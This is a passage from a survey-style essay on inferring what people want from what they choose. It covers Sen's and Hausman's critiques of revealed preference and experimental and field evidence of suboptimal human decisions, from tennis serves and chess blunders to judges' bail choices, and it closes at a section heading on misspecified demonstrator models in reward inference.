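Amartya Sen, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), argued that inconsistent choices can come from consistent aims. A polite guest takes nothing if one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding an apple reverses the choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the axioms of revealed preference. But the guest has a stable aim, which is to eat an apple without taking the last one. The menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine.

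An economist can make seemingly inconsistent choices consistent by describing the options more finely, so that "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different options. In a Markov decision process, this means including the menu in the state. But if every menu creates new options, no two choices can conflict and the axioms no longer rule out any behaviour. Somebody has to judge which differences between situations could matter to the person, and they can't do so from the choices alone.

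Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), objected that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows the beliefs. The commuter who overestimates jams on the bridge is an example. In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), Johanna Thoma accepted that economists must refer to beliefs when they describe the options, but argued that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern in behaviour. On her view, the commuter chooses between the lake road and a motorway they expect to be jammed, and the choice reveals which of those they prefer.

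Thoma's reply saves the theory from incoherence, but an observer who has only the records still has to find out what the commuter expects.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge a person's welfare by their choices without assuming that those choices are consistent. Their criterion counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. For example, the person with a present bias of 0.7 might be offered 5 on Tuesday or a larger amount on Wednesday. On Monday they choose the larger amount, but on Tuesday they choose it only if it is more than 5/0.7, or about 7.14. The criterion therefore ranks a later reward of 8 above the 5, but doesn't rank a later reward of 6 against the 5.

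Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. That can fill some of the gaps, but present bias is not obviously a misunderstanding. The person understood both rewards on both days, yet discarding Tuesday's choices ranks the 6 above the 5, while discarding Monday's reverses the ranking.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned whether people have underlying preferences that could be recovered from their choices. They argued that behavioural economists often picture a person as an "inner rational agent" with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychology that causes mistakes, and then try to work out what the inner agent would choose. They imagined someone with unlimited powers of reasoning in a cafeteria where the layout affects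 what customers feel like eating. Without making any error of reasoning, this person might still want cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is, so correcting errors would not produce a single stable preference.

This objection applies to noisy rationality when researchers treat the Q-values as what the person really wants and the randomness as error. It is much weaker when they use the same formula only to predict behaviour, because a prediction can be accurate even if no inner agent exists.

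## Laboratory experiments on human sequential decisions

An observer in the field sees what people choose, but has to guess what they want and believe. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, usually explains the odds, and pays participants according to their scores. A computer can then work out the best policy, and departures from it are much harder to attribute to hidden preferences.

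### Choices from a budget

The simplest experiments use separate choices rather than sequences. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman asked 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel to divide each of 25 budgets between two accounts. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an equal chance. Afriat's efficiency index averaged 0.88, which allows for wasting up to 12% of each budget. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers adjusted for income and education. The index seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory, although wealthier people may simply have had more practice with financial choices.

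Bellman's method assumes that people maximise expected utility, which is a stronger requirement than having a stable ranking. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested a lenient version of this assumption that allows people any fixed beliefs. Participants divided 100 tokens between two bets, 20 times. In one version, they bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of red, yellow and blue chips in unknown proportions. In half the choices, one bet was on blue and the other was on yellow or red. In the other half, one bet was on blue or yellow and the other was on red. Someone with fixed beliefs about the bag has to use the same probabilities for the three colours in both halves.

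Most participants passed the test for having some stable ranking, but the vast majority failed the test for expected utility. This was true of Californian students and of a general sample of American adults, who bet on a simulated share price instead of the bag. People bought less of a payout when its price rose, as the theory predicts, but they didn't adjust their purchases enough to fit it. The test is strict, since it assumes that nobody enjoys risk and requires all 20 choices to fit exactly. But Echenique and colleagues also measured how far each person was from passing, and small mistakes don't seem to explain the failures. This is evidence against even the weaker claim that people choose optimally given beliefs that may be false.

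### Fifteen rounds and a delayed bonus

*Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem* (Houser, Keane and McCabe, 2002) tests planning with a game designed to be easy to explain but too hard for anyone to solve exactly. In each of 15 rounds, the player sees the current payoffs of two options and picks one. Option 2 pays 4,000 points plus a random amount between −5,000 and 5,000, but never less than zero. Option 1 pays 3,000 points plus a separate random amount from the same range, minus 5,000 points if the player chose option 2 in the previous round. Option 1 also pays a bonus of 7,500 points the seventh, eighth, ninth and tenth times the player chooses it. Ten thousand points are worth a dollar.

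Option 1 is like training for a profession, because it earns few points until the player has put in enough time. A good player therefore takes option 2 only when it offers many more points than option 1, and the required difference changes during the game. In the first round it is 3,733 points. By the fifth, it is about 6,000 for a player who has never chosen option 1, because little time is left to reach the bonus, and smaller for a player who has chosen it every time.

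The players were 139 students at the University of Arizona. They could practise as much as they liked on two days, and played 66 practice games on average before playing once for money.

Houser and colleagues knew the payoffs, so they could estimate how players valued the future, which Rust had to assume in his study of bus engines. They modelled the value a player puts on an option as the current payoff, plus a perceived future value, plus random error. In Rust's model, the future value must satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Houser and colleagues let it be any low-order polynomial in the number of times the player had chosen each option. A polynomial that is zero everywhere describes a player who ignores the future, and one that matches the true future value describes an optimal player if the random error is also small.

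The researchers assumed that players fall into a few types, each with its own polynomial and amount of error. Their program then cycled through these steps thousands of times:

1. Draw plausible polynomials and error sizes for each type, given the players now assigned to it.
2. Draw the share of each type in the population.
3. Reassign each player at random, favouring the types that best explain that player's 15 choices.

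A player's estimated probability of belonging to a type is the fraction of cycles they spend in it. To choose the number of types, the researchers compared models with one to four, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The three-type model scored clearly better than the others.

| Type | Share of players | Earnings lost compared with optimal play | Average practice games |
|---|---|---|---|
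| Near-rational | More than a third | 2.3% | 58 |
| Fatalist | About 40% | 11.7% | 69 |
| Confused | About a quarter | 18.6% | 75 |

These shares come from the 2002 working paper. The abstract of another version of *Behavior in a dynamic decision problem* gives the shares as nearly a third, more than 40% and about a quarter. Someone who took the higher payoff in every round would have lost about 25%, so even the confused players gave some thought to the future.

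Fatalists started well but then adjusted in the wrong direction. If good offers from option 2 had kept them away from option 1, they became less eager to choose option 1 when they should have become more eager. If they had already chosen option 1 several times, they pursued it harder than they needed to. Houser and colleagues interpret this as Fatalists giving too much weight to luck. An observer who didn't know the payoffs and assumed optimal planning might conclude instead that these players come to prefer whichever option they have been choosing. *Building momentum*, a study of how people pursue long-term goals, found a related bias. Its participants tended to choose and persist with the goal on which they had made the most progress, and in both experiments they did worse than a program that looked ahead.

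Much of the individual deviation from optimal play is not visible in the averages. In the first round, just over 75% of players chose option 1, close to the 79% who would have done so under optimal play. The proportions stayed close for six rounds, but only 11 of the 139 players made every choice correctly.

Once the bonus is available and there are rounds to spare, a player should sometimes take option 2 and save the remaining bonuses for rounds when option 1 has a better draw. No player ever did this. The mistake did little harm, but a program restricted to recorded actions would repeat it, however many players it observed.

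The confused players practised the most, so laziness doesn't explain the poor results. Players who understood the game quickly had less reason to keep practising, so this doesn't show that practice was useless. According to the published version, *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem* (Houser, Keane and McCabe, 2004), those who did best in practice also tended to do best when playing for money, though the match was far from perfect. Some players seem to have changed type through learning or extra effort, and the program misclassified others.

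The classification is less certain for individuals than for the group. The program assigned 86% of the real players to one type with a probability of at least 90%. But in tests on simulated players whose types were known, it gave the near-rational players, on average, only a 70% probability of being near-rational.

More than a third of the students came within about 2% of the best possible earnings after roughly an hour of practice, which is impressive. But the game was unfamiliar, and planning well earned them only a few dollars more than ignoring the future. Harold Zurcher had spent years replacing bus engines, and more money depended on his decisions. We can't tell from the experiment whether experience and higher stakes would turn fatalists into good planners.

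### Expecting to make mistakes

People can fail to plan because they misunderstand the world or misjudge what they will do later. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) designed an investment problem in which only the second error should matter. Participants start with a dollar and can withdraw any part of it at a known return, leaving the rest invested. A random draw then determines whether they are offered a high or a low return on the invested money, and they can accept the offer or take a fallback return. The fallback is never worse than the low return, so a sensible person never needs to accept the low return, and the size of the low return should not affect how much they invest.

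In one problem, withdrawing money returns 1.5 times the amount. Investing it has an equal chance of returning 2.2 times the amount or nothing, but after seeing the draw, the person can choose to get the original amount back instead. Someone who always does this after a bad draw can expect 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.6 times the amount, so a risk-neutral person should invest everything. If they expect to accept the zero by mistake after one in four bad draws, the expected return falls to 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.475 times the amount, and they should withdraw everything.

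Chakraborty and Kendall recruited 249 Americans online and gave each 20 of these problems. They dropped the participants who had accepted the lower return more than twice in the second stage, which left 214. About 60% of those remaining invested less when the irrelevant return was lower. They also showed almost no sign of learning, even though they had repeatedly rejected that return.

Inattention can't explain this. The researchers included a simple lottery that paid either three times the money or the same amount as withdrawing, so investing could never pay less than withdrawing. More than half of the participants failed to invest everything in it. Those who did reacted even more strongly to the irrelevant return, investing 75% of their money on average when the low return equalled the fallback, but only 49% when it was zero.

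Chakraborty and Kendall then fitted six models to each person's choices. Some assumed that people ignore the fallback, expect a fixed rate of mistakes, or fail to connect their later action with the return that would prompt it. The best model assumed that people expect their later choices to follow the softmax formula, with mistakes more likely when the payoffs are close. On average, participants behaved as if they expected to choose correctly only about 75% of the time in the second stage.

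The softmax formula is odd here because these participants valued the future as if they would make errors, then made hardly any, which is the reverse of Ramachandran and Amir's model. Excluding the people who erred most exaggerates this contrast. An analyst who assumed optimal planning would misread the participants' caution as a dislike of risk.

With another 251 participants, the researchers added an intermediate stage in which people could withdraw everything. The pessimism was better founded here, because participants made the wrong choice in that stage between 21% and 26% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The models also fit better when they gave less weight to payoffs from later stages. Chakraborty and Kendall attribute this lower weight to the difficulty of imagining later stages clearly. Impatience couldn't have been the reason, because participants received all the money at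 the same time.

People also expect too many mistakes from others. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, gave participants very easy decisions, such as choosing between £0.95 and £1.05. Participants picked the smaller sum 2.37% of the time. In a two-stage version, they chose a box and then one of two sums inside it, and 5.73% of the time they chose the box with the smaller top prize. A separate group asked to predict these choices overestimated the number of mistakes.

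Mistakes were rarer when they cost more, as noisy rationality predicts. But someone who had just chosen the worse box was over ten percentage points more likely than otherwise to pick the smaller sum next. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to some participants being more prone to mistakes than others. A softmax model with the same noise for everyone treats errors as independent, so it will give too much weight to the choices of careless participants and too little to those of careful ones.

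### What happens when the analyst assumes rational expectations

Estimating people's preferences as if they planned perfectly can distort the estimates when they don't. Field data can't show by how much, because the econometrician knows neither people's true preferences nor their true beliefs. In *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?*, Houser and Winter (2002) used a laboratory experiment to fix every preference except how much people mind waiting two weeks for their money.

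Participants shopped for an imaginary product worth 100 tokens to them. Visiting a shop cost one token and revealed its price, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Half the shops delivered at once and half in 14 days, and participants were paid on the delivery date. They could stop at any time and buy from any shop they had visited. Someone who bought for 80 tokens after three visits earned 17 tokens, worth $17. Each of the 68 participants practised and then played ten games, one of which counted for payment. To keep distrust from affecting the results, the experimenters sealed delayed earnings in an envelope, stored it in a safe and guaranteed delivery.

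Houser and Winter estimated each person's discount factor for the two-week delay in three ways, all assuming that people were indifferent to risk.

The most cautious method used only the final purchases. If someone could have 9 tokens now or 12 in two weeks and takes the 9, their discount factor is at most 0.75. This method needs hardly any assumptions about planning, but it reveals very little. It gave no useful limit for 38 of the 68 people, so the researchers set those people's discount factors to 0.5, the middle of the range.

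The usual econometric method also uses the decisions to keep searching. Houser and Winter computed the best search policy for discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then picked the factor whose policy matched the most of a person's choices. A perfectly patient searcher should accept a price of 90 at first, about 87 by the tenth visit and 80 by the nineteenth. An impatient one should accept a lower price, because half of any further offers would come with a delay.

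For the third method, they allowed each person to follow one of 26 rules, including the optimal one. Some were very crude, such as always visiting two shops. A simple rule of thumb matched the most choices, at 96%, while the optimal rule matched at most 88%. Under the rule of thumb, the searcher insists on a profit of about five tokens at first, lowers the target with each visit and accepts any profit from the fifth visit on.

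| Method | Mean discount factor | Median | Correlation with survey of forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final purchases only | 0.59 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| Optimal search | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Best-fitting rule | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The optimal rule fitted less well because people stopped searching too soon. A model that assumes optimal search can explain early stopping only as impatience. But impatient people should refuse delayed payments, and the participants accepted them in 309 of 680 games. The fitted model is a compromise between these facts, and it wrongly attributes part of a planning shortcut to a preference for getting money sooner. The rule of thumb can describe people who stop early but don't mind waiting for payment.

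The choice of method made little difference to the group mean. The means of 0.65 and 0.70 are not significantly different, though with only 68 people the study could easily have missed a true gap of 0.1. Predictions of demand were also fairly similar. Under optimal search, a 1% rise in the price of immediate delivery would cut purchases by about 8%, compared with just over 7% under the rules of thumb.

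It made a large difference for individuals. The estimated discount factor changed for 56 of the 68 people. It rose by an average of 0.30 for 29 of them and fell by an average of 0.19 for the other 27, so most of the changes cancelled out in the mean. One person's estimate went from 0, meaning no interest in delayed money, to 0.75.

Nobody knows these people's true discount factors, so the changes alone don't show which estimates were better. Houser and Winter therefore compared the estimates with answers to a 12-question survey about how much people consider future consequences. Of three correlations with the survey, only the one for estimates from the best-fitting rules was significant, and it was weak (0.18). This is modest evidence that people used rules of thumb. The rules' better fit to the choices themselves is stronger evidence.

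In simulations, optimal searchers earned only 1.3% more than people using these rules of thumb, so treating the participants as optimal would have approximated their earnings very well. But it still changed the estimated discount factor for most of them. This is the most worrying result for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour, because it shows that a demonstrator can be good enough to copy and still depart from optimality in ways that make those inferences wrong.

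### Measuring present bias

Neither 0.65 nor 0.70 is plausible as an ordinary two-week discount factor. At either rate, $100 due in a year would be worth less than one cent today. The participants may have doubted the guarantee. They may also have disliked risk, which Houser and Winter note would lower the estimates. Present bias is another possible explanation, since it lowers the value of a delayed reward only once.

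Money is a poor way to measure present bias, because someone who receives it today doesn't have to spend it today. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used tedious work instead. Participants divided tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates a week apart, once in advance and again on the first date. The second time, they assigned about 9% less work to the first date than they had planned. The estimated present-bias factor, where 1 means no bias, was about 0.9 for work and about 0.97 in a companion study that used money.

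This is better evidence of present bias than a single reversal, since the researchers offered the same trade-offs on both occasions and the average shift was towards postponing work. Some participants may have been busier than they expected, but that alone wouldn't explain why people with more present bias were more likely to want their earlier plan to count. About 59% chose this commitment when it was free, which suggests they partly foresaw the problem, but hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for it.

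## Field studies of experts

Most people in these experiments were playing unfamiliar games for small sums. A learner would prefer demonstrators who have practised for years and have a lot to lose. Professional tennis players fit that description, and an observer can define their reward in advance as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The observer can then check whether the players earn as much of that reward as they could, instead of looking for a reward that makes their behaviour optimal.

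### Equal chances in every direction

In tennis, one player serves throughout a game, and the winner is the first to win at least four points with a lead of two. The server starts each point by hitting the ball to the receiver's left, right or body. A serve that misses is a fault. After one fault the server gets a second try, and after two the receiver wins the point.

A tennis server who always aimed at the receiver's weaker side would be easy to anticipate, so servers vary the direction. Game theorists expect the players to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If serves to the left won 70% of points and serves to the right won 60%, the server would gain by serving left more often, until the receiver guarded that side better. In equilibrium, every direction the server uses must win equally often. Ng and Russell's inequalities assume the same condition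 to infer the reward, but in tennis the reward is already known, so match records can be used to test it.

In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders tested whether professional tennis players follow equilibrium play, under which serves to the left and right should win equally often. They examined about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches, treating each point as a separate contest, and could not reject equal win rates. The result was striking because students had consistently failed to play the equilibrium in laboratory versions of such games. But the professionals switched direction more often than chance would produce, and critics objected that such a small sample could easily hide real differences in win rates.

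Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, answered that objection with ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the theory. Women's fitted less well, but only when the receiver ranked in the lower half. The receiver's rank matters because the receiver evens out the win rates by guarding whichever side the server is exploiting. Using the same method, Gauriot and colleagues decisively rejected equal win rates for the subjects of a classic laboratory experiment, even with only 5,250 decisions.

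Practice and high stakes therefore seem to bring people much closer to equilibrium. But the evidence is better for receivers than for servers. If the receiver guards every side properly, serves in every direction win equally often, so even a careless server loses nothing until the receiver notices a pattern.

### A best response to Djokovic

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the game into much finer situations. They modelled it as a Markov decision process whose state combines the score, including whether a first or second serve comes next (36 possibilities), with the directions of the last two first serves (nine possibilities). This gives 324 states, of which 298 can occur, since a game starts with no earlier serves. Past directions might matter because repeating a serve could improve the server's aim or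 help the receiver return it.

For each state $s$ and direction $d$, the model needs the probability that the serve lands in, $p_{\text{in}}$, and the probability that the server then wins the point, $p_{\text{win}}$. On a first serve, the chance of winning the game is

$$W(s,d) = p_{\text{in}}\big[p_{\text{win}}\,W(s_{\text{won}}) + (1-p_{\text{win}})\,W(s_{\text{lost}})\big] + (1-p_{\text{in}})\,W(s_{\text{second}})$$

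where $s_{\text{won}}$ and $s_{\text{lost}}$ are the states after winning and losing the point, and $s_{\text{second}}$ is the state before the second serve. On a second serve, a fault leads to $s_{\text{lost}}$. The best strategy picks the direction with the highest $W(s,d)$ in every state. The only reward comes at the end, without discounting, so the value of a state is simply the probability of winning the game from there.

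The data came from volunteers who chart professional matches serve by serve. Anderson and colleagues focused on ten server-receiver pairs among six former world number ones on hard courts. They had 1,405 serves by Nadal to Djokovic, far too few to estimate every probability in every state separately, so they used a model with 44 parameters, 12 for the server's choice of direction and 32 for the outcomes.

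They rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten combinations, all except Federer serving to Djokovic. They also rejected equal chances of winning the whole game for six of the ten, using a cautious test that checks only six scores. They then computed the best response to each receiver, which would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. In a wider sample of 99 combinations of server, receiver and surface, the best response beat the player's actual strategy every time.

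Serves to the left and right can have equal win rates on average but unequal win rates in particular situations. Suppose a server wins 70% of points when repeating the direction of the previous serve and 60% when switching. If the server chooses left and right equally often, whatever the previous direction, each direction wins 65% overall. Walker and Wooders would have found nothing wrong, but the server could win 70% by always repeating the last direction, at least until the receiver noticed.

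### How large is the shortfall?

The scoring rules magnify small advantages. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. But the figures for Nadal are still hard to believe. If his chance of winning were the same on every point, going from 71% of games to 91.5% would mean going from about 59% of points to 71%. Male professionals win 64% of points on serve on average, so Nadal would do far better against one of the best receivers in the sport than the average professional does against all opponents, just by aiming differently.

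One reason to expect an overestimate is that, as in offline Q-learning, taking a maximum over noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by keeping the computed strategy fixed and drawing 500 new sets of probabilities around their estimates. The strategy still beat the players' own. This shows that it can still win despite moderate errors in the estimates, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the draws are centred on the same estimates used to compute the strategy. Computing the strategy from half the matches and scoring it on the other half would be a harder test.

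The rejections of equal win rates also depend heavily on including earlier serves in the analysis. Without them, Anderson and colleagues rejected equal win rates for only two of the ten combinations. The players' choice of direction clearly depended on earlier serves in nearly every case. But for most combinations, the researchers couldn't detect any effect of earlier serves on the outcomes, and a server would need such an effect to gain an advantage from them.

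The players may also have known things that the charts omit. If Nadal serves at the body mainly when Djokovic is leaning to one side, those serves will win more often than body serves hit at other moments would. Anderson and colleagues reply that their strategies use less information than the players have and still win more often on average. But they calculate that average from serves the players chose to hit, so it could overstate how often the same serve would win at another moment.

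Finally, the receiver would adapt to the best response, because it never randomises. When Djokovic serves to Nadal, for example, it generally sends first serves to Nadal's backhand and second serves wide, which Nadal would soon notice. For this reason Anderson and colleagues don't advise professionals to adopt these strategies, and they regard a field experiment as the ultimate test. They also computed a less predictable version that mixes directions. For Federer serving to Djokovic, this version improved on his actual serving, but by less than the best response did.

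Elite servers probably leave some advantage unused, but nobody knows how much. Receivers may adjust to a change in serving, and the same problem arises for any program that learns from records of people competing with each other. The outcome probabilities in the records depend on how both sides behaved at the time, so adopting a policy that looks better on paper may change the probabilities that made it look better.

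### Error, false belief or another reward

Anderson and colleagues also asked why the players fall short. They used the softmax model that Rust applied to bus engines, but they fixed the reward and solved for the beliefs, meaning the probabilities that would make each player's choices look best. They compared models of a server who plans the whole game, one who thinks only about the current point and one who thinks only about the current serve. The current-point model fitted best more often than either of the others.

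Given the estimated true probabilities, planning the whole game instead of thinking only one point ahead adds at most one percentage point to the chance of winning it. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the main problem is false beliefs about which serves work, and that the players respond almost optimally to those beliefs. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody asked the players what they believed. A player who varied serves out of habit, without estimating any probabilities, would also appear to believe that all directions were about equally good. Anderson and colleagues also cite the growing market for tennis statistics, which would be surprising if the best players already knew these probabilities.

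Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, took the opposite approach, assuming that players are perfect maximisers and letting the reward vary. The decision in this case is how much risk to take. A bold serve wins more points outright but produces more faults, and players seem to serve too cautiously to win as many points as possible. In 2009, Klaassen and Magnus had treated such departures as inefficiency and judged them small. Dupuy instead supposes that players enjoy winning a rally more than winning with the serve alone. They maximise

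$$P(\text{win the point}) + (\rho - 1)\,P(\text{win it in a rally})$$

where $\rho$ is the value of a point won in a rally when a point won by the serve alone is worth 1. Dupuy estimates that $\rho$ is above 1 for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76 of them. Without this taste for rallies, the players would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and be worth about $33,000 in expected prize money at the 2025 US Open.

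A tennis player may hit a cautious second serve because of a preference, a false belief or an error. Suppose a bold serve lands in 85% of the time, and when it does, the player wins 30% of points outright and 30% in rallies. A safe serve lands in 95% of the time, and when it does, the player wins 15% outright and 37% in rallies. Overall, the bold serve wins 51% of points and the safe one 49.4%. A player who values a point won in a rally 1.2 times as much as one won outright prefers the safe serve, which has an average value of 0.564 against 0.561 for the bold one. A player who cares only about winning points also prefers the safe serve if he believes that the bold one lands in just 80% of the time, which would mean it wins only 48% of points. A third player may know all the figures, want only to win, and sometimes hit the safe serve by mistake.

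Showing the players the correct figures would distinguish the first two cases, since only a player with the false belief would have a reason to change. Dupuy's evidence for the taste is weaker. Players say they want to enjoy themselves, and they spend about 90% of their practice time on baseline rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points on unreturned serves. But players may practise rallies because they are hard to master, and a player who dreads the embarrassment of a double fault would also serve cautiously.

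An observer can also judge an expert suboptimal by measuring the wrong objective. Points won in a lost game don't carry over, so a player who fights equally hard for every point wastes energy. *Rules create unequal rewards* (Yoshizawa, Kawamoto and Takeshita, 2026) compared players on how efficiently they turn points into games. Two women in the data each won 39% of points when receiving. One won 30% of her receiving games and needed 6.3 points per game, while the other won 22% and needed 6.7. The first won more of her points when the score was close or she was ahead, and fewer when she was far behind.

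Yoshizawa and colleagues computed the best trade-off between winning games and playing few points that each of 178 tennis players could achieve with the same average success. Players who won over 70% of their Grand Slam matches came closer to their best trade-off than those who won under half. In a random pair with one player from each group, the stronger player is closer about 80–88% of the time, depending on sex and whether they are serving or receiving.

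An observer who counted points would mistake some good decisions for lapses. Yoshizawa and colleagues inferred effort from results, so their study doesn't prove that top players deliberately save effort. A player who wins the important points through steady nerves would also look efficient and win more matches.

### Chess and American football

Computers have solved every chess position with only a few pieces left, so an observer can know whether a move throws away a win or a draw. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used these solutions to study blunders in millions of recorded games. They found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left to think. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

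That last finding is hard to explain with noisy rationality. If stronger players followed the same formula with less noise, they would blunder less in every position. Instead, some positions seem to mislead stronger players, perhaps because a rule that usually works fails there. However, the solved positions assume a perfect opponent, and a move that loses to a perfect opponent may be a reasonable trap for a human one.

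Fourth-down decisions in American football also raise the question of motive. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick the ball away, kick for three points if it is close enough, or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, at the risk of giving the opponent the ball on the spot. David Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006) used dynamic programming to estimate the value of having the ball at each place on the field. In his sample, teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs on which the average team would have done better by going for it.

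Random error can't explain why coaches chose the worse action nine times as often as the better one. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may have feared blame if an unusual decision failed. In the second case, they were pursuing a personal reward that differed from the team's. Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer's estimates rely on third-down plays to approximate what would have happened.

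Results from other sports are mixed. Gauriot and colleagues describe Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's study of 1,417 penalty kicks in football (soccer), which rejected equal scoring rates to the left and right for only two of 22 kickers, about as many as expected by chance. In baseball, according to Anderson and colleagues, Bhattacharya and Howard (2022) found that pitchers mixed their types of pitch even though some types had significantly better payoffs than others.

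### Judges, doctors and outcomes nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. The judge may also have seen something relevant that isn't in the file. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Ashesh Rambachan (2024) showed how to test for systematic mistakes despite both problems.

Suppose a judge wants to release people who will return to court and detain those who won't. An optimal judge releases a defendant when the risk of not returning, given everything the judge knows, is below some threshold. The threshold depends on how the judge weighs a missed court date against an unnecessary detention, but the observer doesn't need to know it. In any group, the average risk must be no higher than the threshold among the people released and no lower among the people detained. So if two groups share a threshold,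 the people released from one can't be riskier on average than the people detained from the other.

Nobody sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but other judges' decisions help estimate this if courts assign cases roughly at random. For example, a strict judge and a lenient one might each get 100 defendants from the same group.

1. The lenient judge releases 90, and nine of them miss court. The ten in jail might all have missed court or none of them might have, so between nine and 19 of the 100 would do so if released.
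2. Random assignment means that about the same range applies to the strict judge's 100 defendants. That judge releases 60, and five of them miss court.
3. Between four and 14 of the strict judge's 40 detainees would therefore have missed court, or 10–35%.

If 40% of the people this judge releases from another group miss court, no common threshold can explain the decisions. The judge could detain the same number of people and have fewer missed court dates by detaining more of the second group and fewer of the first.

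Using this approach, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct before trial. The test allows for private information and for any trade-off between the two kinds of error, so this is strong evidence. But the researcher must decide in advance which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences. For example, if the judge thinks that jail does more harm to the young, the threshold varies with age and comparing age groups can't reveal a mistake. A judge who passes the test may still not be optimal, since the range for the detained may be too wide to reveal a mistake.

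Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found that doctors tested patients for heart attack whose records showed a low risk and who did not benefit, while leaving high-risk patients untested, some of whom later died. Excessive caution or payment per test could explain the unnecessary tests, but not the failure to test the patients who needed it most, so the pattern points to misjudged risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

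Without something like random assignment, even a long record may not show who decides well. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, studied a decision maker who repeatedly chooses an option and an adviser who repeatedly recommends one. The observer sees only the outcome of the chosen option. If both name the option they think best, the observer can't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have turned out better.

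Babichenko then supposed that both people want the observer to judge them the better informed, and that one of them has all the other's information and more. The observer scores each round and compares the averages. A suitable scoring rule identifies the better-informed person in the long run if the two choose at the same time, but no such rule works in general if one can see the other's choice first.

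With two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed person and lead the decision maker to achieve more than half of the best possible welfare, and a coin toss can already guarantee half.

A program that analyses a demonstrator's records and proposes different actions is in the same position as the adviser unless the records include enough examples of those actions. Tennis records do, because servers use every direction, but the records of a surgeon who always operates in the same way do not.

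### Predicting people as if they were optimal

Economists have an old reply to evidence of this kind. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that an expert billiards player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of the table, whether or not he does, and that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. On this view, a model that assumes tennis players or commuters solve a Bellman equation should be judged by how well it predicts what they will do next, even if they don't solve one.

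Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues (2008) inferred a reward from the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in held-out data. This prediction was too easy to be a good test, because the drivers were using the same roads in the same city and behavioural cloning might have done just as well. The two field experiments with control and treatment groups were a harder test.

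Todd and Wolpin (2006) studied a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The government first introduced it in randomly chosen villages. Todd and Wolpin used only data from before the payments began to fit a model in which parents plan their children's schooling and the size of their family. The model's predictions of the programme's effects were close to the experiment's results.

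Variation in children's wages made it possible to predict the effect of a payment that no family in the data had received. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a payment for attending has much the same effect on the family's budget as a lower wage would. The prediction depends on parents treating the payment and the lower wage alike, which is a much weaker requirement than planning perfectly.

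The other experiment involved readers of serialised fiction. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues also used their model to compare ways of charging for episodes. They concluded that a publisher should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave the weaker ones free, because free access can help keen readers through these and lead them to buy more later.

These are real successes, but they are much weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are what people want. The commuter who loves the lake and the one who wrongly expects jams on the bridge both prefer the lake road by the equivalent of six minutes. An observer who mistook the second commuter for the first would still correctly predict what toll on the lake road would make that commuter switch. The mistake would show only after a change such as widening the bridge.

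## What happens to the inferred reward when the demonstrator model is wrong

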